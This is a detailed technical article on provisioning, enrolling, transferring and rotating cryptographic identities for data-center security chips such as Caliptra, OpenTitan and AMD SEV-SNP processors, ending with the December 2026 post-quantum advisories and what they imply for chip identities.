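Mutual TLS identifies the computer that sends a request, but can't show whether an intruder controls that computer. In Keyfactor's factory setup, the production computer also manages the batches, while the CA logs every certificate. An intruder on the production computer could raise the batch size and submit extra certificate requests. The signing machine therefore needs its own record of how many chips to expect, and the vendor should send that number in a form factory staff can't alter.

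OpenTitan puts more protection into the signing machine. Its provisioning appliance uses secure boot, so it starts only approved software, and it runs signed applications. Before the appliance can use the CA keys, a cloud service authenticates it and sends it the encrypted secrets it needs for signing. This helps if someone steals the whole machine. An HSM would not release its key to the thief, but it might still sign for anyone who could log in. Whether a stolen appliance could sign depends on how long it keeps those secrets, so vendors would benefit from making them expire.

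Restricting testers also protects the chips. In OpenTitan's injection process, the chip accepts secrets only from a sender whose public key is on a list in the signed provisioning software, so a fake appliance on the factory network could not pass that check.

### When the network is down

A CA inside the factory can keep signing certificates without an outside connection. Keyfactor recommends this for contract manufacturers that don't offer real-time internet access on the production line, and for countries such as China, where rules on cryptography may restrict connections to a foreign CA. The factory CA has a certificate from the same root as the vendor's other CAs, so a verifier treats its chips the same as the vendor's others.

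The vendor still needs to know which certificates the factory CA has signed. In Keyfactor's example, the vendor keeps a mirror of the factory CA in its own building, and the two synchronize their databases every night over a dedicated connection. The mirror handles revocation because the manufacturer does not allow the vendor remote access to the machine in the factory. To sign revocation lists in the factory CA's name, the mirror probably needs a copy of that CA's key or a delegated key, which the vendor must also protect.

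With nightly synchronization, the records at headquarters can be up to a day old. A vendor that makes ten million chips a year certifies about 27,000 on an average day. If the factory machine fails before it synchronizes, the vendor could lose the records of those chips, although their certificates would remain valid. Someone with control of the machine could also sign extra certificates and delete their log entries before the next synchronization. The vendor can make deletion easier to detect by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one and having the HSM sign the latest hash at short intervals.

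The signing machine also needs a limit on how many signatures it can issue offline. Rambus' *CryptoManager Provisioning* describes a commercial system in which a central controller works with an offline root authority and distributes data and authorizations to appliances at several manufacturing sites. A vendor could use such a controller to send each site a signature allowance for the next few days. The machine would then keep signing through a short network outage but stop when it had used up the allowance, so an intruder could not get unlimited signatures by cutting the network cable.

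### Counting certificates against chips

An allowance is most useful if the vendor ties it to a production lot. Suppose wafer sort finds 10,000 good dies in a lot. Before the packaged chips reach final test, the vendor authorizes the signing machine to certify at most 10,000 chips from that lot. The machine has to count chips rather than signatures, because a Caliptra chip needs two certificates and may be tested more than once.

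The vendor can then check the results with two sums:

`good dies = certified chips + chips rejected before certification`

`certified chips = shipped + in stock + scrapped or returned + missing`

If the factory rejects 200 of the 10,000 chips before certification, it should certify 9,800. A log with 9,900 certified chips would mean that about 100 certificates belong to keys from somewhere else, or that the count of rejects is wrong. If the log does contain 9,800, but the vendor has shipped 9,000 chips, has 640 in stock and has scrapped 150, then ten are missing. These are real chips with valid identities, so examining their certificates would not reveal a problem. The vendor should find the chips or revoke their certificates.

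The quota alone would not have prevented the first discrepancy, because the 200 rejected chips left 200 unused places that a dishonest worker could fill with false keys without exceeding the limit of 10,000. A list of die identifiers is better than a quota because the signing machine can remove each rejected die. A worker who got past the check that the request came from a chip could still report a die as good, discard it and use its identifier for a false key. To catch this, the vendor has to compare the scrap bin with the records, and perhaps restart a sample of finished chips to confirm that they hold the certified keys.

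The comparison is more convincing if the numbers come from different companies, because a single contractor that supplies them all can make them agree. The foundry knows how many wafers it delivered, the test house knows how many dies passed, and the shipping company knows how many boxes it collected.

Certified chips also need protection on the way to the board maker. Richardson warns that a thief who steals security chips in transit could use them to make signatures that appear to come from the device maker's products. Some suppliers therefore require a password from the device's firmware before the chip will sign. Richardson notes that the firmware probably stores this password unencrypted, so a thief with a copy of the firmware can read it. An accurate list of the chips in the stolen box is more useful, because it lets the vendor revoke their identities.

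### The capacity that ten million chips need

Ten million chips a year is only 0.32 chips a second if production never stops, or 0.63 signatures a second with two certificates per chip. Factories don't run that evenly, and one product can need several identities. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a switch system whose attesting keys may be in external or internal roots of trust or in a TPM, depending on the component. NVIDIA provides a separate certificate chain for each key.

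The following estimate allows for these complications with deliberately demanding assumptions. Each row adds to the one above it:

| Assumption | Signatures per second |
|---|---|
| Ten million chips a year, one certificate each | 0.32 |
| Two certificates per chip | 0.63 |
| Production for 16 hours a day, 250 days a year | 1.4 |
| Peaks at five times the average | 6.9 |
| Four identities for each chip sold, counting other parts on its board | 28 |

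If three sites shared the work equally, each would have to produce about nine signatures a second at the peak. Giving every site the full capacity of 28 signatures a second is safer, because any one of them could then take over from the others.

At 28 signatures a second, the HSM has about 36 milliseconds for each, or 72 milliseconds for an ECDSA and ML-DSA pair. Its speed can differ greatly between the two algorithms, so the vendor needs a measured rate for each. If the HSM can make *E* ECDSA P-384 signatures or *M* ML-DSA-87 signatures a second, the fraction of its time in use is:

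`14/E + 14/M`

An HSM that could produce only 100 ECDSA signatures or 50 ML-DSA signatures a second would be busy 42 percent of the time. The vendor should leave spare capacity because ML-DSA signing time varies. The algorithm discards candidate signatures that could leak information about the key and tries again, and ML-DSA-87 needs about four attempts on average.

These loads are modest for a dedicated signing machine. Even Caliptra, a small circuit inside a larger chip, generates its own certificate chain in a fraction of a second. A bottleneck seems unlikely even at the heaviest load in the table, but the vendor should still test both algorithms on the HSM it intends to buy.

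Storage is not a serious problem for the CA either. An ECDSA signature takes 96 bytes and an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627, so ten million pairs a year take about 47 gigabytes, or 189 gigabytes with four identities per chip. Complete certificates are larger, mainly because an ML-DSA-87 public key adds 2,592 bytes, but a year's records would still fit on an ordinary disk.

Space on the chip is much tighter. The items in CHIPS Alliance's reference fuse map, including all the secrets, key hashes and spare vendor fields, total about 3,400 bytes. A single ML-DSA signature is larger than that, which is why CHIPS Alliance advises storing it elsewhere.

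Tester time costs more than signing. If each chip waits one second for its certificates, a vendor making ten million chips a year loses about 2,800 hours of tester time. An HSM that took the full 72 milliseconds to sign each pair would account for only 200 of those hours, and network delays and software would account for the rest. The full second adds less than two percent to a one-minute test. The vendor can avoid most of the lost time by letting the tester do other work while it waits, or by collecting the requests and signing them later.

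The vendor's main constraint is therefore factory security, which a faster HSM can make harder to maintain. An intruder who controlled the signing machine during an idle hour could certify about 50,000 false chips at 28 signatures a second, or 1.8 million at 1,000 signatures a second. If the HSM enforced a quota for each lot, the intruder could certify only as many chips as remained in the open lots' quotas, regardless of the HSM's speed.

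## Enrolling delivered chips in the operator's own certificate system

A chip arrives at the data center with the vendor's IDevID certificate, and the operator could rely on that alone. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes specifications for data-center hardware, is drafting a common method for operators who also want to issue their own certificate. Engineers from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom contributed to the draft.

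One reason to issue a second certificate is convenience. A fleet may contain processors, network cards and disks from many vendors, each with its own root key. If the operator certifies all of them under one root, its verifiers need only that root's public key.

The other main reason to enroll chips is to protect against a later break-in at a vendor's CA. The operator has to trust that CA when it enrolls a chip. Afterwards, the operator's verifiers check only the operator's own chain, so someone who later steals the vendor's signing key can't use it to get a fake chip past them. Enrollment does not help with chips that arrive after the theft.

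Because the operator's chain is separate from the vendor's, verifiers that check only the operator's chain will not detect when the vendor revokes a chip's certificate for a good reason. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* therefore expects an owner with its own CA to keep a registry that links each chip's vendor-certified identity to its owner-certified one.

### Enrolling one Caliptra chip

CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* describes most of the procedure for Caliptra. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a standard for requesting certificates and signed measurements from the devices in a computer. An SPDM device can store up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots, and Caliptra reserves slot 0 for the vendor's chain.

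The operator's enrollment computer first reads the certificate chain in slot 0, verifies it up to the vendor's root, and requests an attestation from the chip. It should check the firmware, the debug flag and the lifecycle state. The lifecycle state matters because a chip that has not reached production accepts a publicly known test credential for installing certificates. The operator can also compare the serial number with the vendor's shipping list.

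Next, the operator burns field entropy into the chip's fuses. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands*, the enrollment computer requests a single-use 32-byte challenge and replies with an HMAC over the command, the fuse slot number and the challenge, using a key it shares with the chip. Without this check, an intruder could use up the slots, which nobody can refill. CHIPS Alliance's main specification recommends mixing an outside value with the chip's own random output, but the published command has no field for one, so the operator apparently has to rely on the chip's generator.

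The chip then needs a cold reset, which gives it a new LDevID and a certificate signed with the IDevID key. The operator can read this certificate with a command in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*.

Before certifying the new key, the operator's CA needs evidence that the key belongs to this chip. SPDM has a command for obtaining a certificate signing request (CSR), but the CSR is signed only with the key being certified, so it could have come from outside the chip. Caliptra's main specification provides no CSR for LDevID and leaves owners to find their own method.

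The Open Compute Project's solution is to put the CSR in a signed envelope. The enrollment computer sends the chip a new 32-byte random number (a nonce). The chip returns the envelope, a token containing the CSR, the same nonce, and codes identifying the inputs the key depends on, such as the owner's entropy fuses or the first mutable code. The chip signs the token with an attestation key that the operator can already verify, which in Caliptra is the AliasRT key. If the key being certified can't sign its own request, the chip fills the CSR's signature field with zeros, and the operator relies on the envelope's signature.

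*Caliptra Common Commands* also has a command for exporting such a request, but the CHIPS Alliance listing shows no nonce in it, so an operator using that version would need another way to tell that the response was new. IETF's *Remote Attestation with CSRs* (2025), a draft internet standard, reverses the arrangement by putting attestation evidence inside the CSR. The CA can then send the evidence to a verifier, or the device can get the verifier's result first and submit that instead.

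Once the envelope passes its checks, the operator's CA certifies LDevID, and the enrollment computer writes the certificate to slot 2, which Caliptra assigns to the owner. The chip accepts the write only with the owner's authorization, because otherwise an attacker could install a false certificate, lock out the rightful owner, or wear out the flash memory with repeated writes. The enrollment computer then reads the certificate back to confirm that it is correct.

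Finally, the operator records the chip's serial number and its IDevID and LDevID public keys. For everyday attestation, the operator's verifiers then request the certificate chain in slot 2 and check the LDevID public key against that record.

### What the draft still leaves open

The Open Compute Project draft describes the envelope in detail, but four other sections still contain "TODO" notes. They concern how to discover which keys a device has, how to install a finished certificate, how to request a particular certificate during attestation, and what changes for confidential computing, where hardware protects a tenant's data from the operator. Revocation is outside the draft's scope.

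Fabrizio Damato, an AMD engineer and contributor to the draft, has proposed text for some of the gaps. *Device Identity Provisioning* (Damato, 2025) added an installation procedure. One reviewer pointed out that the operator's chain ends at the certified identity key, so the device must attach its own certificates for the later firmware layers before a verifier can use the chain.

Damato (2026), in *device-identity-provisioning*, proposed letting a requester ask for key number 0, which does not exist, and receive a signed list of the device's keys and their inputs. The proposal would also rename the envelope an "attested CSR" and require it to be signed. The current draft lets a requester ask for an unsigned envelope, which would defeat the envelope's purpose. Reviewers were still requesting changes in June 2026.

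CHIPS Alliance has gone ahead before the Open Compute Project's draft is final. Caliptra uses SPDM's own command to list keys, and a slot-mapping command that appears in Damato's 2025 proposal but not in the draft. Until the Open Compute Project settles these details, operators may need different enrollment software for different vendors' chips.

### Defeating a thief who already has the UDS

IDevID lasts for the chip's whole life, so the operator can't replace it if someone copied the UDS at the factory or in transit. Anyone who has the copy can derive every key that depends only on the UDS and the firmware, and can impersonate the chip for as long as verifiers trust IDevID.

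With field entropy, the new LDevID depends on a value that did not exist when the thief copied the UDS. The thief can still sign as IDevID but can't compute the new LDevID private key. If the operator's verifiers accept only the registered LDevID, the stolen UDS is no longer enough to impersonate the chip.

CHIPS Alliance bases this argument on the assumption that the thief can't fully impersonate the chip during enrollment and can't extract the field entropy afterwards.

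The first assumption is harder to guarantee. A thief who has the UDS can choose a field-entropy value, derive an LDevID from it, and sign a certificate for that LDevID with the real IDevID key. The thief can also derive the alias keys and sign an envelope that contains the operator's nonce. Every signature would be valid, so if the thief can also intercept the messages between the enrollment computer and the chip, the operator will register the thief's LDevID as the chip's.

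The operator therefore needs evidence besides IDevID that it is talking to the chip in front of it. CHIPS Alliance expects owners to program field entropy in a "clean room environment". This could mean a direct cable to the machine and no outside network connection. Even then, a thief could have hidden malware and a copy of the UDS in the server's management controller, a small computer that may relay messages to the chip. Checking or replacing that controller's firmware before enrollment would reduce this risk.

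After enrollment, the operator must not accept a new LDevID just because the IDevID key has signed it. A script that automatically re-enrolled any chip with an unfamiliar LDevID would let the thief back in, as would a verifier that fell back to the vendor's certificate in slot 0 when slot 2 failed. A chip that needs a new LDevID must go through the protected enrollment procedure again.

CHIPS Alliance's main specification describes the field entropy space both as four 8-byte slots and as two 16-byte slots, but its fuse map has four 8-byte slots. The total is 32 bytes either way, and the ROM uses all of them to derive LDevID, whether or not the owner has programmed them.

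A single 8-byte slot adds only 64 bits of randomness, which a thief who knows the UDS and the obfuscation key could guess by trial and error. At a trillion attempts a second, trying all 2^64 values would take about seven months. Two slots add 128 bits, which makes the search infeasible. Under CHIPS Alliance's threat model, any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security counts as offering none, so an operator who takes UDS theft seriously should burn two slots at once. The remaining slots are enough for one more renewal of the same strength.

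Field entropy does not help in several other cases:

- The operator leaves the slots blank. LDevID then depends on nothing that the thief lacks, so it is no safer than IDevID.
- Someone reads the fuses after the operator has programmed them, for example while a card is away for repair. That person can copy the UDS seed and the field entropy together.
- An attacker opens the chip in the data center and extracts both values there.

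### Which key to certify

CHIPS Alliance allows an owner to certify IDevID, LDevID or AliasFMC. The right choice depends on how much the owner wants its certificate to imply and how often it is willing to issue a new one.

| Key certified | What changes the key | Can a thief with only the UDS derive it? | What a working certificate implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | Nothing in normal use | Yes | This is the chip the vendor certified |
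| LDevID | New field entropy | No, if the operator has burned enough | This is the chip the operator enrolled |
| AliasFMC | New field entropy, first mutable code, owner key or security settings | No, if the operator has burned enough | The same chip still has the same early firmware and settings |

Certifying IDevID gives the operator a single root for its fleet and protects the operator if the vendor's CA key is later stolen, but not if a UDS is stolen. Caliptra's current design makes this approach awkward because the CHIPS Alliance slot procedure treats IDevID as fixed in the vendor's slot and allows new certificates only for LDevID, AliasFMC and AliasRT. The operator would have to store its IDevID certificate somewhere else.

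LDevID is probably the best default for an operator. Its certificate stays valid through every firmware update, and verifiers can still use the measurements in the later certificates to learn what the chip is running. An AliasFMC certificate gives some assurance about the firmware, but the operator has to issue a new one for every chip in the fleet whenever it updates the first mutable code. An AliasRT certificate would need replacing even more often.

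### Certificates that stop working and start again

The Open Compute Project uses "deactivation" for what happens to a certificate when the key's inputs change. Suppose an operator certifies AliasFMC while the chip has version A of the first mutable code. After an update to version B, the chip derives a different AliasFMC key, so it can no longer produce signatures that match the certificate. If the operator goes back to version A and restores the other inputs, the chip derives the old key again and the certificate works.

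This can be useful when, for example, an engineer unlocks a Caliptra chip for debugging. The operator's certificate doesn't work while the chip is unlocked, and nobody has to revoke and replace it afterwards.

Relying on deactivation to retire bad firmware is risky, because reinstalling that firmware can make the certificate usable again. On Caliptra, the operator can prevent this by raising the minimum security version in the fuses, which permanently changes the AliasFMC key. New field entropy likewise permanently changes the LDevID key.

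Deactivation does not disable a stolen private key or invalidate its certificate, so someone who copied the key before the update can keep using both. To withdraw the certificate, the operator needs a separate mechanism such as a revocation list.

### Several certificate owners for one chip

A company that rents a machine from its operator may want its own certificate for the chip, in addition to the vendor's and the operator's. Caliptra's default layout assigns slot 0 to the vendor, slot 2 to the owner and slot 3 to the tenant, and leaves slot 1 free. The verifier chooses a slot each time it requests an attestation, so each company can check the chip against its own root.

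The companies can certify different keys. In the Open Compute Project's example, the certificate that a tenant issues depends on the first mutable code and the owner's configuration. If the data center operator changes either one, the tenant's certificate stops working, which alerts the tenant to the change. An operator that has certified LDevID would see no interruption. This gives the tenant some control over changes, but a routine update by the operator can disrupt the tenant's service unless they coordinate.

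Storage is limited, so the draft does not require a chip to send the intermediate CA certificates that link each company's root to the certificate that company issued for the chip. Verifiers may have to get these certificates another way.

Each company also needs permission to write to its own slot but not to the others, so CHIPS Alliance gives the vendor, owner and tenant separate credentials. The alternative was to install all the certificates in a secure room and then lock the chip. CHIPS Alliance rejected this because tenants usually enroll chips that are already running in a cloud provider's data center, and a locked chip would need a special unlocking procedure before resale.

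Enrolling a chip over a working network is less safe for the tenant than enrolling it in a clean room is for the operator. If the tenant checks the envelope against the vendor's certificate chain, someone who has stolen the chip's UDS could intercept the exchange and substitute another key. The tenant can avoid this by checking the envelope against the certificate the operator issued for the chip's LDevID, but then it has to trust that the operator enrolled the right chip.

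### Selling a chip to a new owner

Resale raises the questions of who can authorize a chip's firmware and which identity it has. An operator can burn a hash of its firmware-signing key into the chip's fuses, but CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* points out that this effectively ties the chip to one owner.

A separate Open Compute Project specification, written by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, covers transferring control of the firmware. The owner can install a firmware key that disappears when the power goes off, or lock it in place with a second key. Before a sale, the owner unlocks the chip and removes its own keys, which returns the chip to a default state where it relies on the vendor's firmware key. The buyer can then install a new key without contacting the seller.

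The first person to reach an unclaimed chip can take control of its firmware. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk to keep the process simple, and expect owners to detect a wrongful claim through attestation. If an owner loses the unlocking key, the vendor can override the lock during a repair, although vendors may let owners disable this override.

A chip's LDevID does not change when the chip is sold, because the field entropy is still in the fuses. The seller's certificate still matches the chip, so the seller has to remove the chip from its register and revoke the certificate. The buyer can check IDevID against the vendor's root and enroll the chip with its own CA. But a new LDevID requires an unused fuse slot, and CHIPS Alliance doesn't generally expect a second-hand buyer to have one. Without one, the buyer has to assume that nobody read the fuses while the seller owned the chip.

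OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a design that gives a chip a new identity for each owner. The chip has a Creator Identity, which the vendor certifies, and an Owner Identity, which each new owner can certify with its own CA. The Owner Identity depends on a random secret that the chip replaces at each transfer.

To sell an OpenTitan chip, the seller wipes its secrets and signs an unlock command. The command includes a random number specific to that chip and that period of ownership, so nobody can reuse it on another chip. The buyer supplies a set of public keys, and either the seller or the vendor signs them. When the chip next starts, it checks this signature, erases the old owner's storage, generates a new owner secret and stores the buyer's keys. It keeps the seller's keys until the buyer's software has started successfully, in case the new keys are faulty.

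Because the old secret is gone, the chip can never again use the seller's certificate. OpenTitan keeps the ownership state in flash memory, which the chip can rewrite, so a sale doesn't use up a fuse slot. Caliptra can't easily do the same because the manufacturing processes for large, advanced processors generally don't provide flash memory on the chip.

In a later OpenTitan document, the seller can unlock the chip for any new owner or only for one the seller has endorsed, which protects the chip in transit. In the original design, the vendor can endorse a buyer but can't unlock a chip that still has an owner. A thief therefore can't get a locked chip transferred by deceiving the vendor. However, if a company closes without unlocking its chips, a buyer may be unable to take them over.

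A second-hand OpenTitan chip can also be harder to verify, because its Creator Identity depends on firmware that an owner may update, and an update can invalidate the vendor's certificate. OpenTitan acknowledges that the buyer then has to trust the identity certificate the seller provides, unless owners share a registry. Caliptra's IDevID doesn't depend on firmware, so a buyer can check it against the vendor's root no matter how many owners the chip has had.

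## Replacing keys and algorithms while the fleet is in service

A data-center chip can outlast several firmware releases, the CA that certified it and perhaps the signature algorithm in its ROM. Some of its keys change with every firmware update, but the IDevID key never changes. The vendor can only issue a new certificate for it.

In almost every replacement, verifiers need to accept the new key before anyone relies on it, and keep accepting the old key until nobody relies on it.

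| Key | Usual reason to replace it | Overlap between old and new | Result of a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias keys | Firmware update | Verifiers accept both versions until the last chip has restarted | Healthy chips fail attestation |
| LDevID | Suspected theft | None, because the old key disappears at the cold reset | Operator's verifiers reject the chip, and stored data may be lost |
| Issuing CA | Schedule | Old CA certificate must outlast the chips it covers | New chips can't present a complete chain |
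| Root | Schedule, theft or a weak algorithm | Verifiers trust both roots, possibly for years | Verifiers without the new root reject chips |
| Firmware-signing key | Schedule, theft or loss | Chip accepts both keys until someone revokes the old one | Chip rejects its own firmware |
| IDevID | No replacement possible | None | None |

### Alias keys and LDevID

A chip automatically makes new alias keys when it starts new firmware, so the operator's main job is to prepare the verifiers. The operator gets the new measurements from the vendor and adds them to the verifiers' list of acceptable values. It then updates a few chips, checks that they pass attestation, and updates the rest of the fleet. After the last chip has restarted, the operator removes the old measurements and, if the old firmware had a flaw, raises the minimum security version in the fuses.

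If the firmware arrives before the new measurements do, an automated system may shut healthy chips out of the network. Raising the minimum firmware version too early is worse because nobody can lower it again, so a chip can't return to the earlier release if the new one has a serious bug.

An operator can renew an LDevID certificate any number of times because renewal keeps the same key. Replacing the key requires new field entropy, so the operator can do it only while unused fuse slots remain.

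The chip keeps the old LDevID key until the next cold reset, which replaces it with the new one. Before burning the fuses, the operator should move work off the machine and re-encrypt any data that depends on the old key's secret. Caliptra's version-limited storage keys are derived from the LDevID CDI, so after the reset the chip can no longer decrypt the data they protected. After burning the fuses, the operator resets the chip, repeats the protected enrollment and revokes the old certificate.

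If an operator burns the fuses but leaves the enrollment for the next maintenance visit, a power failure in the meantime would cause a cold reset, and the chip would come back with an LDevID that no verifier recognizes.

### Issuing CAs and roots

A vendor should create a new issuing CA well before the production line needs it. The intermediate CA issues a certificate for the new CA's key, and the vendor publishes that certificate and adds it to any device image that carries the upper part of the chain. The vendor then checks one finished chip with an ordinary verifier before switching the line to the new CA. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 adapter takes its upper three certificates from its image, so it could not present a complete chain if the factory changed CAs before the image was updated.

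After the old CA stops issuing certificates, verifiers still need its own certificate, which may expire while the chips are in service. Before it expires, the intermediate CA can issue a new one with the same name and public key but a later expiry date. The signatures on the chips' certificates still verify, so the chips don't need to be updated. This works even if the vendor has destroyed the old CA's private key.

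Replacing a root takes longer because no higher CA certifies it. Every verifier has to receive the new root key by a route it already trusts, such as a signed software update. Meanwhile, the vendor can use the old root to certify the new one, so that verifiers that haven't received the new root can still accept chips issued under it. The vendor can also use the new root to certify the existing intermediates, so that verifiers that have only the new root still accept older chips.

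The vendor may not know when every verifier has switched to the new root, particularly if its customers' customers also check the chips. If a thief has the old root key, the vendor can't use that root to introduce the new one, because the thief could introduce a false root in the same way. Leaving the old root in place is also dangerous, because a verifier that has installed a strong new root but kept the weak one will still accept forgeries. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchor remains.

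### Firmware-signing keys

Caliptra's fuses have slots for sixteen hashes of vendor firmware-signing keys. The fuse map published by CHIPS Alliance has a field next to each hash for the type of post-quantum algorithm. Each slot also has separate revocation fields for ECDSA, ML-DSA, and LMS, a hash-based signature scheme that also resists quantum computers. The owner has a single slot with its own three revocation fields.

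A slot's hash covers a list of public keys, so the vendor can revoke one key and continue with another from the same list. Caliptra 2 firmware needs both an ECDSA signature and a signature made with the slot's post-quantum algorithm, so someone who learned to forge ECDSA signatures still could not sign firmware for the chip.

To change keys, the vendor signs a new release with the next key. The operator installs the release, restarts the chip to confirm that it works, and updates any backup copy that the board uses for recovery. The operator burns the revocation bit for the old key only after completing these steps. If the bit is burned first, the chip will reject its existing firmware at the next cold reset and will not start normally until someone supplies an acceptable image. If the operator forgets to update the backup copy, the same failure will occur later, when the main copy is damaged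 and the board has to use the backup.

Until the operator burns the bit, anyone who has stolen the old key can sign firmware that the chip accepts, so the overlap should be short after a theft. The change also produces a new AliasFMC key, so an operator that certified AliasFMC needs new certificates ready.

The provisioning guide lists all sixteen hashes as fuses to write in the manufacturing state, and only the revocation bits for the field. A vendor that follows the guide has to create its spare keys before the chips ship and then guard private keys it may not use for years. Fifteen of the hashes are in a partition labeled for production, so the hardware may allow later additions if the vendor leaves that partition unlocked, but the guide does not describe a procedure for this.

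The fuse map has no revocation fields for the eight key hashes that authorize debugging in production. If one of those keys leaked, the vendor might be able to move the affected chips to the ProdEnd state, for which the guide's access table shows no debug unlock, but it would have to do this on every chip.

### AMD's separate key for each firmware version

AMD's server processors handle firmware updates differently. Their SEV-SNP technology protects a cloud customer's virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that hosts it. A small security processor on the same die measures the virtual machine and signs an attestation. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the signing key derives from fuses set at manufacture. A verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificate chain.

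AMD calls this key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It is an ECDSA P-384 key that depends on a secret in the chip and on the security version numbers of the chip's firmware:

`VCEK = derive(chip secret, firmware version numbers)`

The version numbers cover the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode. If AMD fixes a flaw in any of these and raises its version number, the chip gets a different VCEK. Someone who stole the VCEK for the flawed version can't use it to sign as the repaired version.

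In the three-level certificate chain, the AMD Root Key certifies the AMD SEV Key, which certifies each VCEK. The first two are RSA keys. To get a VCEK certificate, the operator or verifier sends the chip's identifier and version numbers to AMD's Key Distribution Service, a public web service. The certificate contains the same identifier and version numbers. The verifier compares them with those in the attestation, then checks the signatures and decides whether the firmware is recent enough.

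The chip takes no part in the certificate request, so AMD must be able to compute the public key for a chip it sold years ago, even when the chip runs firmware written since then. This implies that AMD keeps a secret from which it can derive each chip's keys, a practice the designers of DICE advised against. In return, AMD certifies the key for every firmware version, whereas a DICE chip certifies its own firmware keys.

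As with Caliptra's key ladder, newer firmware can reproduce the VCEK of an older version, but not the reverse. So, unlike with DICE alias keys, the chip can keep signing with the old version's key after an update while the operator collects the new certificates from AMD. The operator then changes the reported version and finally commits the update, which prevents rollback. If the operator changes the reported version before collecting the certificates, customers receive attestations for which they may have no certificate, although those with an internet connection can request one from AMD.

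The method doesn't help if someone steals the chip secret itself, because the thief would then have every version's key. Each customer can also see from the certificate exactly which processor it is using. A cloud provider that doesn't want this can load a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD certifies for the provider instead of for one chip. An attestation signed with a VLEK shows that the hardware is genuine AMD hardware but not which chip it is, so nobody could use it to count chips.

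### Android's short-lived certificates

Android phones once received their attestation private keys in the factory. To protect users' privacy, Google's rules called for many phones to share each key, and suggested batches of at least 100,000. When one phone leaked its key, Google could not revoke that key without also rejecting every other phone in the batch.

Google's replacement, remote key provisioning, became available with Android 12, and Google announced in 2022 that Android 13 would require it. Each phone has a key pair whose private half never leaves its secure environment. The factory has no attestation secrets to protect because it reads the public key and uploads that to Google.

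When the phone first goes online, it generates several new key pairs for attestation and sends the public keys to Google in a signed request. The signature traces back to the registered key, through a DICE certificate chain in newer versions. Google checks that the factory registered the phone, then issues short-lived certificates for the new keys. The phone assigns different keys to different apps and requests certificates for more keys when its supply runs low or the current certificates are about to expire.

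Renewal allows a mild form of revocation, because Google can stop issuing certificates to a phone and wait for the old ones to expire. It also makes changes higher in the chain easier. In early 2026 Google began moving remotely provisioned phones to a new root by issuing their next certificates under it. Phones with factory-installed keys had to stay on the old root.

Android had more than three billion active devices in 2021, although only the newer models use this scheme. If 500 million phones each made one request a month, Google's servers would handle about 190 requests a second. A million data-center chips on the same schedule would together make one request every two or three seconds, so server capacity would not prevent a chip vendor from adopting the same scheme.

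Devices might not have the connectivity they need to replace their certificates. A phone that stays offline too long runs out of valid certificates, unless it also has a factory key to fall back on. A data center with no outside connection would need a local server to collect requests and bring back certificates. A long outage at the vendor could also leave working chips unable to attest.

When Google introduced the scheme, it said it had divided its servers so that the one checking a phone's registered key does not see the attestation keys. This should prevent Google from matching an app's attestation to a particular phone, but users have to trust Google to maintain the separation. A vendor that copied the scheme would also learn roughly how many chips each operator had switched on, even if a proxy hid the chips' network addresses.

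### What officials and AI companies announced in December 2026

Short-lived certificates make it easy to change the keys at the end of the chain, but the key the factory registered, which on phones has generally been an elliptic-curve key, stays the same. A chip with a fixed IDevID has the same problem. Three announcements in December 2026 made the problem more urgent.

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (NSA, 2026). The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the government's guidance the same day in the *Joint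 statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026).

The next day NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed the research results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. It told organizations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and it plans a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that this confidence appears to concern Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, and not the undisclosed findings.

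On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

None of these statements names an algorithm. Valsorda infers from the NSA's technical advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably weaker than cryptographers had thought, because the NSA tells organizations to look for them but still allows P-384 and RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory could contain the same choices whether or not there is a new attack. The public evidence doesn't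 settle whether 256-bit curves are weaker than thought, and it doesn't show that ECDSA is broken.

Caliptra and AMD use P-384. The advisory, as Valsorda quotes it, accepts P-384 as a minimum for roots when organizations update their infrastructure. He considers this a stopgap.

The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so buyers who don't ask for quantum-resistant versions may later have to replace the equipment. The warning applies whichever algorithm is affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems.

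### Chips with two identities, and chips with one

A Caliptra 2 chip has both an ECDSA P-384 identity and an ML-DSA-87 identity when it leaves the factory. ML-DSA-87 is the version of ML-DSA that CNSA 2.0 requires. If ECDSA fails, the operator doesn't have to give the chip a new key but must change what its verifiers accept.

A verifier that accepts either signature is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, because a forger can choose which one to present. Requiring both signatures is safer, and protects the operator even if ML-DSA is the flawed algorithm. While old and new chips are both in service, the operator needs a list of which chips have both identities. If the verifier relies on the chip to report this, an impostor can claim to be an older model.

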